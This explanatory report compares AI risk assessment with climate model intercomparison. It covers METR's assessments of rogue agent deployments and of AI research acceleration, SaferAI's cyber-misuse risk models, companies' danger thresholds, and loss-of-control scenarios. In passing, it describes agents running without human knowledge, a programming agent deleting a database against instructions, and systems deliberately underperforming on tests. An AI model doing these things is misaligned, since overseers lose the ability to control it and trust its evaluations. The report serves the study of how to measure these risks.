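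The guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of what an AI system can do. It does not cover attempts to break a system's safeguards, studies of how much a system helps a person with a task, tests of how a system is inclined to behave, or the interpretation of results. These are the parts of evaluation that matter most for misuse and loss of control. Members of the network had discussed them with AI companies and researchers in San Diego in 2025, but according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they did not settle whether evaluations should use risk models. The network has therefore made much more progress on standardizing one input to a risk estimate than on standardizing the estimate itself.

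### Two developers test each other's systems

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's released systems. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of their external safeguards for the tests, and they published their findings that August. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude systems declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own systems declined less often but made more mistakes, so the ranking depended on how refusals were weighed against mistakes.

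When developers test each other's systems, the results can in principle show how much of a gap between their risk estimates comes from the systems and how much from the assessors. In an invented example, developer A estimates that attackers using its system would succeed 2% of the time, and developer B estimates 12% for its own. These two estimates alone can't explain the sixfold gap. Each developer then assesses the other's system, and A estimates 4% for B's system while B estimates 6% for A's. Both developers therefore estimate a success rate twice as high for B's system as for A's, and B's estimate for each system is three times A's.

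| Assessor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2% | 4% |
| Developer B | 6% | 12% |

Both developers now rate system B as twice as risky as system A, and developer B's estimates are three times as high as developer A's for each system. Developer B's estimate for system B is therefore six times as high as developer A's estimate for system A.

OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this calculation. The AI systems they tested overlapped, but each company used its own tests, and the results had no common scale. The exercise was still useful because each company's tests could reveal problems that the other's had missed. In early 2026 an outside assessor examined both companies and two others.

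### One assessor at four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR considered whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a group could withstand different levels of security and monitoring.

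Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI systems, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about what the systems could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR grouped the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

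METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

In this exercise, one assessor applied the same scenario to several developers, whereas in CMIP many groups simulate one planet. METR could have used this design to show how the four companies differed, but it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between them on capabilities or safety. The public got one overall conclusion, while CMIP publishes the runs of individual models. Because METR was the only assessor, the exercise also could not show how much the conclusion depended on METR's judgement.

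METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company and combine the results to judge whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk. The plan did not aim to compare companies. The public has good reason to ask about the whole industry, since one badly secured company could be enough to cause a disaster, but a combined answer gives a weak company little reason to improve.

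The terms of participation limited the report further. A company could leave at any point before it had approved its own non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed this, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

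METR says it made these concessions because it needs good relations with the companies. It accepts no payment for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their systems and let it use them for free. The European Banking Authority can be much blunter because the law requires banks to take part.

METR staff have also tested companies' internal monitoring of AI agents. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week test at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another at OpenAI, published in October. Both found several new weaknesses. The Anthropic test had one tester and covered only some of the company's systems, while the OpenAI test was run by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research. The number of weaknesses found therefore doesn't show which company was better protected.

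### Common questions for each developer

By the autumn, AI companies were promising more outside scrutiny. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety. She pointed out that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

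In October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing loss-of-control risk that at least makes the questions more uniform. It has three parts:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- Control: whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- AI research: how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

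If every large developer agreed to this, readers could compare developers' answers to the same questions. But under the proposal the developers would all work with METR, so the assessor would again be the same. Readers could see how much the answers depended on the assessor only if a second organization answered the same questions about the same developer.

### When two assessors read the same evidence

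Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own AI systems, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. This is closer to a climate intercomparison, because the developer and an outsider judge the same systems from much the same evidence.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its systems automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the system, persuaded it. Two climate models can also have the same sensitivity for different reasons, and comparing only the results would miss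 the difference in both cases.

The next report, in August, led to an open disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarizes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause.

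Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

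METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI systems Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The two organizations hardly differed over the number, but they disagreed about how to treat an uncertain estimate that lies almost exactly on a threshold. An estimate of 1.97 falls short if the rule requires the best estimate to reach 2, but it meets the test if a plausible crossing is enough. The second reading makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for certainty would make the warning late. Anthropic could settle this by stating in its policy how sure it has to be that the threshold has been crossed.

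METR took most of its figures from Anthropic, so its check was not fully independent. If Anthropic's index of capabilities were wrong, both METR and Anthropic would probably be wrong, just as the faulty ozone file made all the climate groups wrong.

### More access and more redaction

The November review was part of a larger investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) probably came from the exercise that METR's website dates from August to October 2026. It covers one company and one question, while the spring exercise covered four companies. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026.

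Anthropic gave METR much more material this time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes training data on computing power, test scores for unreleased systems, forecasts for a future system and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased systems to the data raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

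Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing the details might speed up the process that worries METR. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

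METR's three publications show how the terms varied within a single year.

| Publication | Companies | What a company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Four | Leave silently, or redact its own non-public information | METR left out some supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic | Redact any part or block publication | No redactions |
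| Acceleration assessment, November | Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the strongest powers over the October review but did not use them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal risk report. Redaction seems to have depended more on the material's sensitivity than on the formal terms. Deeper access may therefore improve assessors' conclusions but leave the public with less of the supporting evidence.

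Readers of the public evidence still disagreed. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others. If it let two of these organizations answer the same question separately, using the same internal data, they could publish both estimates without the data. Readers would then know how much the estimates differed, even if they could not see why.

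## Published scenarios for AI misuse and loss of control

Two evaluators can answer the same question about an AI system only if they have the same scenario in mind. Researchers have published many AI scenarios, but some describe the future of a whole society and others describe a single way harm could occur.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has written five accounts of how a world with advanced AI might develop. They are the closest AI equivalent of the five SSPs. A threat scenario is much narrower. It starts with an AI system in particular circumstances and follows a chain of events to a harm, such as a criminal group using the system to extort money from a small company.

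Assessing a threat scenario still requires assumptions about the wider world. The number of criminals with a powerful AI system depends on how freely companies release such systems, and the damage depends on how well the victims have defended themselves. An assessor could use an account of the future with AI in a calculation only if it included figures like those that accompany the SSPs, such as the number of people with access to the strongest systems.

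### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed published threat scenarios concern cyberattacks. They come from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
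3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make no significant use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the harm per year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) narrows 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack to nine. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to attacks by a leading state's spies. The SaferAI team favoured attacks that were already common and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This makes the estimates easier to ground in evidence but leaves out some attacks that AI might newly make possible.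 The team accepts this bias and argues that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over 12 months.

Each of the nine risk models calculates

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual harm is $50 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 60 and the success rate to 8%, the harm rises to about $115 million. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI compares their contributions on a logarithmic scale. Here the higher success rate accounts for 56% of the increase, and the extra groups and extra attempts for 22% each.

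### One scenario from attacker to damage

In one of the nine scenarios, an organized criminal group breaks into a small company's network, extends its access, copies and locks the data, and demands payment. SaferAI divides the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve. In the risk model, the attack fails if any step fails, so SaferAI multiplies the steps' probabilities of success.

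The team based its starting figures on crime statistics, incident reports and case studies from before criminals made much use of AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the figures. To test this kind of review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test with one expert.

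SaferAI then invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They based their estimates on two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, the specialists imagined an AI system that could reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but would usually fail at anything harder. They estimated how well a criminal group with full access to this system would do at a given step.

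The risk model has ten quantities, so each specialist had 50 cases to estimate. For each case, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates.

To combine the specialists' answers, a computer picks one specialist at random, draws a value for every quantity from that specialist's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Because each set of values comes from one specialist, a pessimist's high estimates stay together, and the final range reflects differences of opinion between the specialists.

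This takes weeks of expert time for a single scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI asked an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Results from nine risk models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated annual harm was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It was much higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The largest increase with existing systems was in fraudulent emails from amateurs. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

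The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated specialists thought that AI tools of the time might get in the way of highly skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how the simulation treats uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates an average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

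average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 20, 50 and 400. Their weighted average is 103, because the highest value is so large. If a simulated specialist then gives 40, 55 and 80 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises but the weighted average drops to 57. The simulated specialists often gave narrower and more even ranges than the starting figures, so the calculated harm could fall even where they expected little change.

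SaferAI also ran the simulated specialists on the small-company scenario, which makes a small intercomparison. The human and simulated specialists gave similar probabilities, differing by up to 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human specialists' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, and comparisons between those scenarios are more useful than their dollar figures.

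Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

### Whether two benchmarks say enough

A critic of the method has objected that scores on two benchmarks are weak evidence of what an AI system would do in the world. It might be better to show experts everything known about a system and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. The experts could then allow for effects that the risk models leave out. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and potential victims will spend more on defence.

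SaferAI's researchers agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and they are working on adding other evidence, such as tests in simulated company networks and records of incidents. They defend the narrow questions by saying that experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them the same way. But they don't know whether this advantage remains after the answers are multiplied together.

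The objection is strongest for scenarios that the benchmarks hardly cover. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest estimated increase was in fraudulent emails. The risk models also hold defences constant and assume that attackers can get around all of an AI system's safeguards. But even if the total is no more accurate, the narrow questions still make it easier to compare assessors. If two experts give only a total, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about what the AI system can do.

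The choice of indicator is already out of date. SaferAI chose Cybench partly because AI systems were still far from a perfect score; the best scored about 60% in late 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and other researchers had rejected Cybench as a measure because scores were so close to the maximum.

### Comparing companies' thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies, aiming to turn them into minimum standards that an outsider could check. The table paraphrases the wording they compared, which dates from April 2025 to April 2026.

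| Company | Cyberattack threshold | Automated AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since February 2026 | Progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws (the lower of two levels) | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

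The differences had practical effects in April 2026, when researchers ran new AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as reaching the "High" threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require any precautions for this result, though Anthropic could still take them.

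Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to harm, while OpenAI's refers to what an AI system can do. Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's approach to estimate expected harm, which puts both thresholds on one scale. This also lets them account for who has access, since the same system does more harm if anyone can download it than if only the developer's staff can use it.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. By their calculation, public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, while access for approved customers only would add about $0.3 billion. To bring the added harm down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 divided by 68) of the level under public access.

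The researchers acknowledge that most of these inputs, apart from the global total and the test results, are their own assumptions. They set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. Their calculated total depends little on the test in the simulated network. A system that never completed the attack would still add about $50 billion, because most of the harm comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as email fraud.

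They also calculated the chance of a complete attack on a company network in two ways. The test gave 60% for Mythos Preview. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, adapted from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, gave 8.4%. Both figures are meant to estimate the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of about seven. Some difference is to be expected because the two attacks have different aims.

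Under the minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI system could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figures. To prevent one lucky run from triggering this requirement, they propose that the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate must be above zero. But a single success in ten attempts would still be enough, because the lower end of the usual 95% interval would be about 0.25%.

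For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found that the three companies' lower thresholds have similar wording. All three refer to helping people with limited expertise or resources. Google DeepMind's threshold also mentions "reference scenarios" but does not itself describe them. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a numerical standard because there is no record of comparable attacks from which to estimate probabilities, and no widely accepted test is both difficult enough for current AI systems and broad enough to cover the whole path to harm. Two companies could therefore reach different verdicts despite the similar wording.

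### Speed as the threshold for automated research

Automated AI research has no precedent and could make many dangers worse without leading to one particular harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their standard on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. It applies when AI makes a company's progress at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months.

They chose five because it fits all three companies' wording. They read Anthropic's threshold as progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which produces 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate also produces 12 extra months, four for each month that passes.

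The index used to measure progress combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, the score of its best system rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before the announcement of Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year before then. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

The equivalence holds only for those periods. If a company progressed at 2.7 times its old rate for a full year, it would gain about 20 extra months of progress without ever triggering the common standard. A company could meet Anthropic's own threshold long before that. The dispute between Anthropic and METR over whether progress had doubled would not have arisen under a threshold of five. The common standard is this lenient because it is a minimum that every company has already accepted, and such a minimum cannot be stricter than the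 most lenient company's threshold.

The standard also detects fast progress only after it has happened, when the developer can already use the new AI system to go faster still. And the index does not show why progress sped up. A company that bought far more computing power could cross the threshold with little help from AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress may call for precautions whatever its cause.

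### Twelve scenarios for loss of control

Researchers do not agree on what counts as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI law, defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, counts only cases where there is no clear path to regaining control. For example, a programming agent once deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. This arguably fits the EU definition but not the report's, because people could easily stop the agent.

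Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tried to clarify the term by collecting other people's scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in a pandemic and two in the failure of vital infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

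They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Deviations are separated from the next category by a threshold of $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from one that the US government has used for national emergencies. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in damage, so none of them is a deviation. The literature that Stix and colleagues reviewed therefore contains concrete scenarios for disasters, but none for the small failures that a developer is more likely to see first.

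Stix and colleagues plot the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. But they use the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal and the second axis adds no information. A brief but very expensive accident and a slow one that nobody can stop would appear at the same point if they cost the same, even though they require different precautions.

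Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is. Probabilities are harder to estimate for loss of control than for cyberattacks, partly because there is no equivalent of step 3 in SaferAI's method. Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so an assessor can start from the rate of past attacks and estimate how AI changes it. Loss of control over an AI system cannot happen without one, so there is no earlier rate to start from.

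In loss-of-control scenarios, the AI system itself is the attacker, so an assessor has to judge what it would try to do as well as what it can do. Tests may not reveal either. Murray and colleagues point out that if an AI system deliberately did badly in tests, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. Averaging estimates from more experts would not help if they all relied on the same scores. METR's assessment of four companies did not give a probability for rogue deployments.

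Some of the circumstances are easier to specify. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and governments consider what an AI system is used for and where, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. They propose these as ways to reduce risk, but two assessors would also have to agree on them before comparing answers. For example, an agent that can only suggest changes to a program poses a different risk from one that can install them without asking.

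### What developers commit to on paper

Developers describe their approach to such risks in published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

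Companies scored especially low on the points that matter for comparing risk estimates. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. For loss of control, the companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards.

Most of the raters worked at SaferAI, and they based their criteria on a risk management approach that SaferAI promotes, so a company that prefers another approach would lose points. They also rated what the documents promised, which may differ from what companies do. At least one framework, Anthropic's, has changed considerably since the ratings. Even so, the low scores on acceptable risk agree with what Anterola and colleagues found when they compared the thresholds word for word.

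Outside bodies ask companies for frameworks but don't require a common scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has described what frameworks typically contain: how the company identifies and assesses risks, its thresholds, its safeguards, the conditions under which it would pause, and who makes the decisions. A company can cover all of these with its own scenarios. The EU Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Murray and colleagues also cite the Code as a reason to analyse systematically how harms come about.

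California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues explain that the fine is for breaking the company's own framework. A company with vague commitments has less to violate, so the law gives it some reason to avoid the precise scenarios and numbers that a comparison would need.

### The missing parts of a reference scenario

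A climate scenario has parts ranging from a written story to a finished input file. The published AI scenarios include some of these parts for cyberattacks and fewer for loss of control.

| Part | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Nine scenarios with an attacker, a target and a type of attack | Twelve scenarios with a concrete outcome |
| Steps from the AI system to the harm | Listed in a standard vocabulary | Different in every source |
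| Starting figures | Estimates for attacks without AI | None |
| Measure of the AI system | Public tests, which go out of date within months | No accepted measure of what a system would try to do |
| Surroundings | Defences held constant, safeguards assumed to fail | Categories for use, tools and permissions, without fixed values |
| One version chosen for everyone | None | None |

The ransomware attack on a small company is the closest to being ready for use as a common scenario. SaferAI has published a complete set of starting figures for it, and human experts have estimated the effect of AI. Another team could use the same starting figures with its own estimates of that effect. The team would first have to decide how well the company defends itself and how much of the AI system's ability criminals can use, both of which SaferAI's risk model simplifies.

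There is still no loss-of-control scenario with a fixed setting and an agreed sequence of steps. Researchers could write one without knowing its probability, just as ScenarioMIP publishes scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Apollo Research has collected 12 loss-of-control scenarios, but their authors were making different arguments, and unlike the SSPs, the scenarios were not designed as a set for comparison.

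## How a reference-scenario exercise for AI could be run

Every group in CMIP simulates the same planet, so when two climate models project different amounts of warming under the same emissions, at least one of them is wrong. AI developers, however, assess different AI systems, so two developers could start from the same scenario, publish very different risk estimates, and both be right. In an exercise for AI, every team would therefore need to assess the same set of systems as well as use the same scenario.

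### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C estimate the yearly probability that an AI system will contribute to a certain serious harm. Small probabilities often differ by factors of ten or more, so it is easier to write them as powers of ten. Here −3 means 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000, and −2 means 1 in 100. Each estimate has three parts:

estimate = −3 + team effect + system effect

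The team effect is how far a team's methods push all its estimates up or down. The system effect is how much more or less dangerous than average the AI system really is. System A is the safest, with a system effect of −0.2. System B is average, at 0, and system C is the most dangerous, at +0.2. Developer A's team is pessimistic and adds 0.5 to every estimate. Developer B's team adds nothing, and developer C's team is optimistic and subtracts 0.5.

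If each developer assesses only its own system, A publishes −2.7 (1 in 500), B publishes −3.0 (1 in 1,000) and C publishes −3.3 (1 in 2,000). A's system, which is the safest, then looks four times as dangerous as C's, which is the most dangerous. Nobody could discover the mistake from these three figures, but it becomes visible when every team assesses every system.

| Team | System A | System B | System C | Team's average |
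|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| Developer B | −3.2 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Developer C | −3.7 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| System's average | −3.2 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.0 |

The self-assessments are on the diagonal. Every column contains one estimate from the pessimists and one from the optimists, so their effects cancel and the column averages rank the systems correctly. System C's average is 0.4 higher than system A's, which makes it about 2.5 times as dangerous. Likewise, the row averages show that developer A's team gives probabilities ten times as high as developer C's.

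The table gives the right order but doesn't show whether the overall level of risk is right. If all three teams used the same flawed test and their estimates were ten times too low, every number would be lower by 1 and the differences between them would stay the same.

Real estimates would also fit the formula less closely. A team might understand one developer's systems better than another's, or give a different answer if it repeated the work a month later. The organizers could measure how much repeated assessments vary by having two groups from the same organization assess the same system separately, much as climate modellers repeat a run to measure natural variability.

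With eight developers, a full table would require 64 assessments for each scenario, and each developer would have to let seven competitors examine its system. Using a reference AI system that anyone can download would reduce this to 16 assessments, because each developer would assess only the reference system and its own. In the example, a reference system of average danger would get −2.5 from developer A's team, −3.0 from B's and −3.5 from C's. Subtracting these scores from the self-assessments gives −0.2, 0 and +0.2, which are the true system effects.

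Nobody in this design checks a developer's assessment of its own system, so a developer could be strict with the reference system and lenient with its own. Adding two outside teams that each assess all eight systems and the reference system would give every self-assessment two independent comparisons. It would bring the total to 34 assessments, still about half the full table.

### Proposals that draw on climate science

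Nobody seems to have published a plan for a CMIP of AI risk. AIMIP follows CMIP's rules, but Henn and colleagues explain that it compares simulations of weather and climate, not AI risks. Other proposals borrow different parts of climate research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that a leading AI research conference should learn from the IPCC. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) mentions the SSPs among earlier scenario projects relevant to its own scenarios.

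Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the nearest proposal in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They suggest keeping several risk models that differ slightly in structure or inputs and comparing the results, and they cite climate science and the study of infectious diseases as precedents. They argue that confidence should rise if models with different assumptions give similar answers, and that any divergence shows which assumptions matter most. Two models could also give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which precaution would help most, and that answer may be all a decision requires. The chemical plant teams and the banks likewise agreed much better on rankings than on amounts.

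Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results, and point to Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to calculations that have predicted past outcomes better. This part of the proposal is less convincing because there are almost no past cases of severe AI harm to test predictions against, whereas weather forecasters see every day whether they were right. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 10,000, and they start with equal weight. After ten years without a catastrophe, their weights would still be nearly equal, at 49.8% and 50.2%.

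Agreement between risk models also deserves less confidence than the proposal suggests, unless the teams worked from different evidence. There is therefore a stronger case for comparing risk models to find where they disagree than to produce a trustworthy average.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that groups may build their risk models so differently that comparing the outputs becomes a research problem in itself. They also report that some workshop participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up with new risks.

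Critics of a climate-style approach to AI have mostly had the IPCC in mind. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, note that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change and more entangled with national interests. An IPCC report takes five to seven years, and much of the best information about AI belongs to companies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* adds that AI research has no widely accepted method for long-term forecasting. That is a serious objection to trying to describe AI in 2040, but it applies much less to an exercise about AI systems that already exist and harms within the next year.

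### Two scenarios, field by field

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often write scenarios and calculate risks in separate projects. A scenario written without a calculation in mind is likely to omit something the calculation needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes defining an AI system's use, operating conditions and boundaries the first step of risk management, before anyone looks for dangers.

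In misuse scenarios, the attacker is the part that assessors most often leave vague. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would record these before running any tests, as medical researchers register trial plans in advance.

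The table gives two scenarios, and all the values in it are invented. The misuse scenario is a ransomware attack on a small company. The loss-of-control scenario is a rogue deployment, the danger that METR assessed at four companies.

| Field | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or deployment | Five criminals who work together regularly, can use existing attack tools but not write new ones, and know little about the victim's business | 1,000 copies of the AI system, working as programming agents inside its developer |
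| Resources | $50,000, rented servers and a full year | Permission to start computing jobs, up to 1% of the company's capacity |
| Access | An ordinary paid account | Most of the company's code, but not its security settings |
| Safeguards | The AI provider refuses harmful requests and closes suspicious accounts; the victim has backups but no security staff | A second AI system reviews every action, and staff examine anything it flags within a day |
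| Period | The calendar year 2027 | The calendar year 2027 |
| Baseline without AI | The same criminals with the tools in common use in 2022 | None; teams use the reference AI system in the same job for comparison |
| Outcome counted | The criminals lock the company's data and it loses more than $100,000 | Agents run outside approved jobs for a week before any employee notices |

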